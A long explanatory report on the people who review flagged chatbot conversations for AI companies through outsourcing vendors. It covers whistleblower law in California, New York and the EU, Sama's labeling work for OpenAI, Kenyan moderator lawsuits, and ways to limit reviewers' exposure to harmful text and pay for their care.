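OpenAI promises that people can always report to an outside authority without telling the company first. How far the law protects them depends on where they work, who employs them and what they report.

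California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text enacted by the California Legislature gives whistleblower protections to a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also protected contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among changes that answered opponents' concerns.

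Even a covered employee could not use the law's provision on catastrophic risk to report the surgeon. The provision covers only a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A scam that people direct does not qualify, however many victims it has, and neither would a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge. Of the cases in a misuse queue, suspected weapons work comes closest to qualifying.

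California's general whistleblower law is broader, because any employee can report a violation of any law, including SB 53. An employee could report, for example, that a company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this law also leaves out contractors, though someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that he is really its employee. A vendor's employee in California could probably use the law against the vendor. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, so the threat of a lawsuit is likely to matter more.

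New York's new AI law does less for whistleblowers than its older employment law. As introduced, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* had a whistleblower section on the "protections, rights and obligations of employees". That section was already missing from the table of contents of the bill the New York State Legislature passed in 2025, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes its removal to amendments signed in March 2026. The version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 also has no such section.

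The act leaves rights under other laws intact (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026). One of those laws, New York's general whistleblower statute, protects former employees and independent contractors "who are not themselves employers", according to a legal article on JD Supra. They need only reasonably believe that someone has broken or will break the law. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the state protects reports of serious danger to even one person. A reviewer at a vendor in New York who reported the man asking about his former wife's street would have much better protection than SB 53 offers.

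The EU's Whistleblower Directive addresses outsourcing most clearly. Article 4 covers contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and people working under their supervision and direction, such as a vendor's reviewer in Dublin. The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in certain fields, such as consumer protection and personal data. A poor decision to leave a scammer's account open may not breach any of those laws.

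US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The original bill would cover independent contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial danger from AI. Congress had not passed it by March 2026, when the law firm Cooley described the states as regulating frontier AI "in the absence of federal legislation".

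None of these laws was written for the reviewer in Manila, and she probably can't rely on any of them. She may have rights under Philippine law, but the decision she objects to may have been made in San Francisco.

### Talking to journalists

Much of what the public knows about Facebook's vendors came from moderators who talked to reporters, but talking to the press is also the riskiest way for workers to report problems. OpenAI counts leaks to the media as misconduct and treats removing documents from its systems as theft unless the law protects the removal. The reviewer's best evidence also contains the victim's private messages. Instead of copying this evidence, she could note the case numbers and dates so that an authority could demand the files, though her confidentiality agreement might cover even those notes.

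In the EU, a worker who goes public has legal protection only in limited circumstances, which OpenAI's policy summarizes for its staff there. Protection can apply if the worker has already reported the problem and seen no appropriate action in time, if the worker reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

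Some confidentiality is necessary in this work, because reviewers read private conversations and learn how the company catches criminals. But Tighanimine and colleagues obtained two confidentiality agreements from Sama, a vendor that has moderated content for Meta, and these went much further. The agreements defined confidential information so broadly that it included facts about employees and the company's operations. In practice, workers could not safely discuss their own hours, tasks or performance standards. The duty lasted for five years after workers left, and Sama could seek money as well as a court order to stop them talking.

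SB 53 forbids AI developers from using contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it does not place the same restriction on agreements between a vendor and its reviewers. An AI company could close this gap by requiring vendors' agreements to state that staff may report concerns to the client and to public authorities. Reviewers should also get a copy of the agreement in a language they read. Sama did not give the two workers copies of their agreements when it hired them.

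Short contracts can silence workers without a legal threat. One Sama worker's contract was renewed twice for a year, then for a week, and then for three months. A worker in the study said that raising concerns had no influence and could get a person fired. Others had to train new colleagues, which they took as a sign that they were easy to replace. An AI company that asks experienced reviewers to train newcomers should therefore make sure the reviewers know their own jobs are safe.

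A vendor with a single large client has reason to discourage complaints even without instructions from the client, because it could lose the contract. Tighanimine and colleagues describe the case of Daniel Motaung, a moderator who demanded better conditions at Sama. They write that Sama, Meta and Majorel acted together against workers who joined his protests. This is one side's account, since the companies' conduct has been the subject of lawsuits in Kenya and five of the paper's seven authors belong to the moderators' union.

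A small increase in each reviewer's willingness to report a problem can make the client much more likely to hear about it. Suppose all 40 reviewers on a queue notice the same problem and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it to the client. The chance that at least one of them does is *1 − 0.99⁴⁰*, or 33 percent. If each has a 5 percent chance, it rises to 87 percent. This assumes that the reviewers decide independently, which is no longer true if they have all seen a colleague lose her job, because that affects all their decisions.

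### Using data protection law to recover contracts

The agreements came to light because Tighanimine and colleagues used European data protection law to audit working conditions. The law lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them, and the organization normally has a month to reply. Five former workers joined as fellow researchers. Three in Kenya had worked for Teleperformance, a Paris-based vendor that now owns Majorel, and two in Nigeria had worked for Sama, which has offices in the Netherlands.

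Each worker listed the data that the employer had probably collected, then asked the employer whether it held any and requested the details. Workers who received incomplete replies sent up to three more requests. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025, and the extra requests produced more information in only one case.

Both vendors at first answered that Kenyan law applied, not European law. Teleperformance made workers use an online form that sent replies from a no-reply address, and one reply contained a broken link. It offered payslips through a website, but two of the three workers no longer had their passwords and the third couldn't download anything. Sama sent much fuller files, though one worker's file had no payslips and was at first missing a page containing 8 of the 17 clauses in his confidentiality agreement.

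The workers eventually recovered three employment contracts, an appointment letter and the two confidentiality agreements. Teleperformance's contracts listed two of the workers as customer service representatives, although both had moderated content. One had heard when he was hired that he would only translate. An auditor who counted moderators by job title would have missed both. At both vendors, bonuses of up to 20 percent of monthly pay depended on targets that the contracts didn't specify, and workers said they never saw their evaluation scores. One worker had received a document showing a performance rating of zero and a pay raise.

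The findings about the contracts are solid because the documents came from the companies themselves. They don't show how common such terms are, since the sample was five people at two vendors, none of whom reviewed chatbot misuse. The legal argument is weaker than the paper suggests. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that the law applies whenever a company moves personal data into or out of Europe. Under the law's wording, the test is whether the company processes the data as part of a European office's activities, offers services to people in Europe, or monitors them. The vendors partly gave in, but no court decided the question.

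Reviewers of chatbot conversations could try the same method, preferably before they leave the job. Teleperformance told one former worker that it deletes performance reviews and training records 12 or 20 months after someone leaves. A current reviewer might obtain her accuracy scores and how long she spent on cases. She could not obtain her colleagues' scores, so an outsider would need requests from many reviewers to learn about the whole team.

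Vendors sometimes agree to be evaluated by outsiders. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, examined Sama's contracts and at first found that the company met none of Fairwork's standards. Sama then changed 24 policies and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but only 3 in the next evaluation. Publishing a score gave the vendor a reason to improve, at least for a while. But a vendor that expects a bad score can refuse to cooperate.

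### What companies have to publish

The EU requires large social networks to publish some facts about their moderators. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. These platforms must report the people they assign to moderation, broken down by official EU language, and describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support. They must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each language. The article does not require them to separate employees from vendors' staff or to report attrition.

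No stand-alone chatbot was on the Commission's list at the start of 2026. ChatGPT's search feature has more than enough European users for the Commission to designate it as a very large search engine. But the staffing rules in Article 42 apply to very large platforms, not search engines, so designation would not force OpenAI to publish how many people review chats or in which languages. Grok is partly covered because it is built into X, a designated platform, but X's report on its moderators still wouldn't show who reads flagged conversations with Grok.

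American rules will add little. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, but vendors' staff are not covered, so their complaints need not appear in it. California dropped a plan for independent audits of AI developers while its bill was in the legislature, and Cooley notes that New York's amended law doesn't require audits either. Those audits would have concerned catastrophic risks, but an auditor inside the company might also have asked who reads the flagged conversations.

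### Questions for an auditor

An auditor of an outsourced team should choose the sites and cases herself and interview reviewers, including some who recently left, without their managers present. The AI company and the vendor both have to release all of these reviewers from their confidentiality agreements for the interviews. The table lists what the auditor should be able to find out and how much of it the public can learn now.

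| Question | Where the auditor would look | What public documents answer today |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms read flagged conversations, and where? | Contracts and access logs | OpenAI names two vendors for business products, and Microsoft promises to use only employees; most other answers are vague |
| How many people review, in which languages and at what hours? | Payroll and shift records | Nothing for chatbots |
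| What share of flags do software, vendors and employees each decide? | Logs of the review platform | Nothing |
| How does the AI company pay the vendor, and what targets does it set? | The contract and any bonus schemes for staff | Nothing |
| How often are labels wrong, by language and type of misuse? | A random sample that experts relabel without seeing the first label | Nothing |
| How many reviewers left each queue last year? | Staff lists, including moves to other clients | Nothing |
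| What happened to the cases that reviewers escalated? | Case files, including rejected escalations | OpenAI publishes its number of police referrals but not the escalations behind them |
| Who may close an account or call the police? | Written procedures and system permissions | OpenAI describes two stages of human review but not who employs the people in each |
| Can a reviewer go past her employer with a concern? | The AI company's policy, the vendor's rules and the confidentiality agreement | OpenAI's policy answers for its own channels, but its vendors' agreements are not public |
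| How many concerns came from vendors' staff, and did those people keep their jobs? | Complaint records matched with staff lists | Nothing |

AI companies have a good reason to show some of these figures only to an auditor. If a company published its error rates for each type of misuse and its number of reviewers for each language, scammers would know which tricks work best and which languages have few reviewers. Large social networks publish their reviewer numbers by language anyway. Attrition and the number of concerns raised by vendors' staff would be of little use to scammers, so an AI company could start by publishing those.

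## Protecting the people who read harmful material

An auditor could use staff lists to count how many reviewers left a queue last year, but not how many left because of what they had read. On a single shift, a reviewer who handles dangerous cases might read a detailed fantasy about abusing a child, a teenager's plan to kill himself and a man's threats against his former wife. Someone on the spam queue reads almost nothing like this, so the danger of the job depends a good deal on the queue.

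Most evidence on how reviewing harmful material affects people concerns social media moderators, many of whom watched videos. Text may upset some people less because it has no images or sound. But a moderator can often recognize a violent video from one blurred frame, while a reviewer has to read a story to find out what happens in it. She also has to read the disturbing details closely to tell a novelist from someone planning an attack.

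A video of a killing usually shows something already over, but a man who asks an AI model about his former wife's street may still harm her, and the reviewer who reads his questions may never learn whether anyone stopped him. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) compares people who review harmful content to social workers, because both face distress that they can't prevent.

### How much harm the work does

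According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier research found burnout, changed beliefs, post-traumatic stress disorder and secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering. But much of that research covered volunteers and people who do small paid tasks online. Researchers know less about people who review content for a living, so some have looked to other occupations. Steiger and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, compared moderators with journalists, emergency dispatchers and detectives who work on sex trafficking. The comparison makes lasting harm plausible but can't show how common it is among reviewers. Dispatchers can also send an ambulance, which may make the calls easier to bear.

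Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people in the summer of 2023 and interviewed 22. Participants moderated content, labeled data or did red teaming, which means trying to get an AI model to give harmful answers. They described inadequate support and tools at work and poor career prospects.

In the survey, 78 percent called themselves full-time employees and 21 percent full-time contractors. The two groups are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues recruited through both technology companies and vendors and, to protect participants, did not ask who employed them. Someone with a permanent job at a vendor could therefore have counted as an employee. There were also only 14 contractors, so a difference of less than about 30 percentage points between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

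The most detailed medical evidence comes from a lawsuit in Kenya. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist, examined 140 former Facebook moderators about a year after they stopped the work, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. He found that many still had signs of PTSD and major depression. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* adds that at least 40 moderators in the case were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication.

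An examination by a psychiatrist is better evidence than a questionnaire about stress. But everyone Kanyanya examined was suing, and there was no comparison group. The moderators had also lost their jobs, which could explain some of the depression. Job loss is less likely to explain the nightmares and flashbacks about particular posts that they described in their petition, as reported in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*.

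How researchers find participants can greatly change the rate of illness they measure. Suppose 100 people start reviewing and 30 of them develop a serious disorder. Half of those 30 leave within a year, compared with a fifth of the others. A survey of the people still at work would find the disorder in 15 of 71, or 21 percent. If 60 percent of those who became ill and 10 percent of the others join a lawsuit, 18 of the 25 plaintiffs, or 72 percent, have the disorder. Researchers could not get the true rate of 30 percent from either group alone.

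A better study would examine contractors, including those who later leave, before they start and at intervals afterward. It would compare them with colleagues at the same firm who review spam, who have the same pay, managers and job insecurity but read little that is disturbing. Adding the AI company's own employees who read the same dangerous material would show whether outsourcing makes a difference.

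Working conditions probably cause some of the harm. Sonia Kgomo, who moderated Facebook content for Sama, wrote that the amount of content, as well as its type, gave her insomnia, anxiety and migraines, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Hidden costs of outsourcing digital labor in tech industry exposed*. Pidoux and colleagues stress that the data workers who have protested in Africa object to their conditions, not the work itself. The Kenyan petitioners likewise considered the job important, partly because it kept disturbing posts away from children.

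### Sama's work for OpenAI

The best documented case of a vendor's staff reading harmful text for an AI company is Sama's work for OpenAI in Kenya. The *Time* investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on accounts from four anonymous employees and hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, many of which seemed to come from the worst parts of the internet. Sama's labelers marked descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could train a classifier to detect such text. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and the labelers did not investigate misuse or make decisions about anyone's account. But they spent all day reading much the same material as misuse reviewers do.

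About three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each subject. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of bestiality, so text alone can cause this kind of harm.

The workers, Sama and OpenAI disagreed about the conditions.

| | Workers and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Said it set no productivity targets |
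| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Said Sama was responsible for pay |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could only attend group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time | Had understood that Sama offered individual counseling |

The disputed number of passages makes a large difference to how much workers read. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. If they averaged 300 words, then 200 passages a day came to 60,000 words, roughly a short novel of abuse and violence. Sama's figure of 70 passages would still mean 21,000 words a day. The evidence on pay is fairly strong because it comes from documents, but the evidence on volume and counseling is mainly conflicting accounts.

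OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the labelers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. The hourly rate gave Sama no direct reason to hurry the labelers, but they could earn commission for speed and accuracy, and all four workers said that pressure to produce more left little time for counseling.

The most junior labelers earned a basic salary of $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. OpenAI had understood that they could opt out of any work without a penalty. But a labeler who opted out permanently would probably have lost the $70, more than a quarter of her income before commission. Extra pay for disturbing work is fair, but a company that wants people to feel free to stop should keep paying it for a few months after they do.

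The arrangement ended eight months early. In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images, some of which were classified as child sexual abuse in a billing document. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began, and that it then stopped the pilot and canceled all its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and had not opened them.

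Workers told Perrigo that managers had given them another reason, a *Time* article about Sama's moderation for Facebook. Three days after the article was published, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both reasons may have played a part.

Ending harmful work protects people much less if they lose their income with it. Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022. Most of the labelers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. When managers explained that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content, the workers replied that the job was how they provided for their families.

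### Moderators in court

Facebook settled with moderators in the United States in 2020, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* notes. The settlement left no judgment on how much a company owes to reviewers employed by its vendors. Courts in Kenya have come closer to deciding this.

Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* traces two lawsuits by moderators. Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He wants moderators in Kenya to have mental health support similar to what Facebook offers its employees elsewhere. In March 2023, more than 180 moderators who had lost their jobs brought the second case, alleging unfair dismissal and claiming that Meta told its next vendor, Majorel, not to hire former Sama moderators.

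Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it and that it did not employ the moderators. In the second case, a judge found Meta to be their "true employer", partly because they worked with Facebook's software. An AI company that runs the review platform can check a vendor's work, but this control may also help persuade a court that the company is the reviewers' employer. The company could accept this risk and take some responsibility for reviewers' health, which it has good reason to do anyway.

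In June 2023, the court ordered Facebook to provide the moderators with medical, psychiatric and psychological care while the case continued. Mediation failed later that year, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In December, the court declined the moderators' request to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop both cases.

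There has still been no trial. The court postponed a ruling in Motaung's case in February 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that on April 22 the court ordered a Meta director and several other witnesses to answer questions about their written statements. The moderators dispute the director's statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. The court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim but did not set a date for the hearing.

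*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the dispute was still open in November, when a group called The Oversight Lab demanded compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms.

A newer Kenyan lawsuit concerns AI training. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that 30 former workers have sued Meta and Sama over material that included video from Meta's smart glasses. One plaintiff says that everything on his screen on his first day was sexual, that his job description hadn't mentioned this, and that he later had to sort sexual and violent content involving children.

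Sama had announced in January 2023 that it would stop moderating content and focus on labeling data for computer vision, the software that interprets images. If the new allegations are true, the labeling work exposed people to much the same material as moderation had. An AI company that wants to protect a vendor's staff should therefore check what material they see, whatever the contract calls the job.

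### What might protect reviewers

Researchers have proposed many ways to make this work safer, but most of the tools they have studied were for images and video. Zhang and colleagues list blurring, greyscale, hiding faces, muting sound and controlling the speed of a video. These make sense for a photograph that a user uploads to a chatbot, and a reviewer can switch them off when she needs more detail. They don't help with a written fantasy, because blurred text is unreadable.

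The closest equivalent for text is to show less of it. Software could display the sentence that raised the flag and hide the rest until the reviewer asks for it, or replace a graphic scene with a plain summary. That may be enough for an obvious violation, but the reviewer needs the context for a difficult one, such as the romance scam. She may also repeat any mistake in the AI's summary. A company could test this by having some reviewers label partly hidden text and others the full version, then comparing their errors and distress.

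Playing Tetris right after viewing disturbing material is meant to interrupt visual flashbacks. It might help someone like the Sama labeler who had recurring visions, but his images came from reading, so the method would need testing on people who review text.

#### Exposure limits and rotation

OpenAI believed that Sama limited how much explicit content each person read. A client that runs the review platform can enforce such a limit itself instead of trusting the contractor to do it. It can record how long each reviewer spends on severe categories and stop assigning her that material when she reaches her limit. The limit should be set in hours, because twenty long chats can be worse than a hundred short ones.

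Rotation, where many reviewers take turns on the worst queue, has less certain benefits. Suppose the worst chats take *H* = 120 hours a week to read. Six specialists would each spend 20 hours on them, and 24 reviewers taking turns would each spend 5. If the harm to each person grows as the power *p* of her hours, the total harm to *n* reviewers is proportional to

*n(H/n)ᵖ = Hᵖn¹⁻ᵖ*

If *p* is 1, rotation spreads the harm more evenly without changing the total. If *p* is 2, meaning harm builds up faster as exposure increases, moving from 6 reviewers to 24 cuts the total to a quarter. But if *p* is one half, meaning the first few terrible chats cause most of the harm, the same move doubles the total. None of the research above gives a value for *p*. Until someone measures it, a company should be wary of rotating everyone through the worst queue. It could instead offer short, voluntary periods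 there to people who can leave the queue without losing their jobs.

#### Warnings before the work starts

One Kenyan moderator told the court that nobody had warned him what the job involved. On his first day, one of the first videos he reviewed showed militants making five men dig their own graves and then killing them. He stayed because he did not want to lose a job he had just started. A warning before he accepted the job would have given him a much easier choice.

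In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people in universities and industry who design tasks involving harmful material for crowdworkers, people who pick up small jobs on open online platforms. The designers had no common standard for warnings. They relied on their own sense of what would upset someone, and often learned of harm only from indirect signs after workers had finished. Many saw a trade-off between warning workers and getting good data.

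That worry has some basis, because a warning changes who does the task. If everyone with experience of abuse opts out, the labels may be less well judged. But a reviewer who is too distressed to concentrate doesn't produce good labels either. The interviews show how designers think about this trade-off but don't measure its size.

Warnings also work differently at a vendor, because a reviewer there has to take the next chat in the queue, while a crowdworker can close a task and choose another. A label such as "graphic self-harm" before each chat may help the reviewer prepare, but it doesn't let her decline the chat. She needs an honest description of the work and a few realistic examples before she signs the contract, then a chance to move to a milder queue at the same pay.

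#### Counseling and recovery time

Sama and the labelers agreed that counseling existed but disagreed about whether people could really use it. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) notes that Sama markets itself as offering living wages, medical cover and mental health support. A client could check how many reviewers attended a session in the past month and how many canceled one because of work. The vendor should have only these totals, not the reviewers' names.

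A reviewer who is afraid of losing her contract may not tell a therapist hired by her employer that she can no longer do the job. The AI company could instead pay an outside clinic directly, let reviewers book without asking a manager, and ensure that neither company sees their medical records. This should make reviewers more willing to ask for help, though none of the studies above compares independent counseling with a vendor's own.

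Even good counseling helps only if workers have time for it, and a fixed time allowance does less good as shifts get longer. Documents filed in the newer Kenyan case show a seven-hour schedule with 46 minutes for breaks and 28 for wellbeing. Muthoni reports that working hours were to rise to eight hours and 26 minutes by January 2026, while the break was to fall to 30 minutes.

The cost of paid recovery time is predictable. If 40 reviewers earn $20 an hour and each spends one hour of an eight-hour day on recovery, the AI company pays $200,000 for that time over 250 working days. A reviewer who closes five cases an hour closes 35 in the other seven hours, so recovery time adds 57 cents to the cost of each case. The contract should exclude the recovery hour from average handling time, or supervisors will have a reason to discourage reviewers from taking it.

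### Whether AI makes the work easier

Software can spare people a lot of disturbing material, and Meta hopes it will. But Qian and colleagues note that as companies automate routine labeling, the work left for people becomes more complex and sensitive.

Suppose ten reviewers share 10,000 flagged chats a month, of which 500 contain severe abuse or violence. An AI then handles 8,000 of the chats, including 100 of the severe ones. The table shows the monthly load on each reviewer if the company keeps all ten, and if it cuts their number in proportion to the remaining work.

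| | Chats per reviewer | Severe chats per reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the AI, ten reviewers | 1,000 | 50 |
| With the AI, ten reviewers | 200 | 40 |
| With the AI, two reviewers | 1,000 | 200 |

The same software can therefore reduce a reviewer's exposure by a fifth or quadruple it, depending on how many reviewers the company keeps. In the last row, her number of chats hasn't changed, so a contract that counts only cases would show no increase in her workload. The company needs to set staffing by the hours of severe material left for people to read, and should expect to pay more per case as the easy cases disappear.

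A company can also choose more carefully which cases the AI decides. If software decides only the clear cases, people will get the unclear ones, which may or may not be disturbing. The company could let software decide graphic cases at a slightly lower level of confidence than harmless-looking ones, as long as mistakes are easy to reverse. A wrongly closed account is fairly easy to restore, so software could close accounts over obviously abusive stories and leave appeals to people. The lower threshold would not suit cases involving suicide or threats of violence, where a mistake could lead to someone's death.

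Someone still has to supply the examples, as Sama's staff did for OpenAI's detector. Today's models need far fewer new labels to detect a familiar kind of abuse, but experts have to read some harmful material to write the test sets and check for new patterns. These experts need the same limits and care as reviewers, even if they are few and well paid.

### What outsourcing changes

When an AI company outsources the review of harmful chats, it and the vendor each make decisions that affect the reviewers' health. The AI company decides which chats need a human reader and how many to send, and the vendor decides how many people to hire, how long they work and when they can see a counselor. If the number of severe chats doubles, the AI company may notice only a longer queue, while the vendor has to deal with reviewers who can't sleep.

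When asked about pay and counseling, OpenAI said both were Sama's job. That may be true under the contract, but OpenAI chose the material and the price. According to SOMO's *Kenya*, Motaung argued in his 2022 lawsuit that Meta used outsourcing to distance itself from responsibility. In the moderators' case, Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say that professionals looked after moderators' mental health.

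Governments that compete for outsourced jobs may also hesitate to make them more expensive. Fairwork (2025) points out that Kenya's president has promised a million jobs through IT-enabled services, with outsourcing firms like Sama as a priority. But clients can require good working conditions in their contracts, and Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that outsourcing firms can improve conditions when clients demand it.

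The work would still be harmful if companies hired everyone directly. Blackwell's workshops included people ranging from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents, and she found that technology companies' staff also felt overburdened and isolated from their closest peers. Some of what her participants described is burnout from too much work and too little influence, rather than trauma from violent material. More staff would relieve the burnout, but trauma also calls for treatment and less exposure.

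Direct employment makes it easier to support a reviewer who becomes ill, because she can move to another team and keep her salary and health insurance, if the company lets her. A vendor's reviewer may lose both when the client leaves. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) describes such a case from April. Sama promised the staff counseling and help with the transition, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*. But the symptoms Kanyanya found had lasted at least a year, and a vendor that has just lost one of its largest contracts is in a poor position to pay for long treatment.

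The AI company can pay for that care while the work is still going on. If it puts 50 cents into a separate fund for every hour its 40 reviewers work, and each works 2,000 hours a year, the fund receives $40,000 a year. If half of the reviewers leave that year, it can cover $2,000 of treatment for each of them. Some will need none and others much more, so the money should be shared according to need. An independent clinic should run the fund and keep it open to reviewers for at least two years after they leave, even if the AI company has changed vendors.
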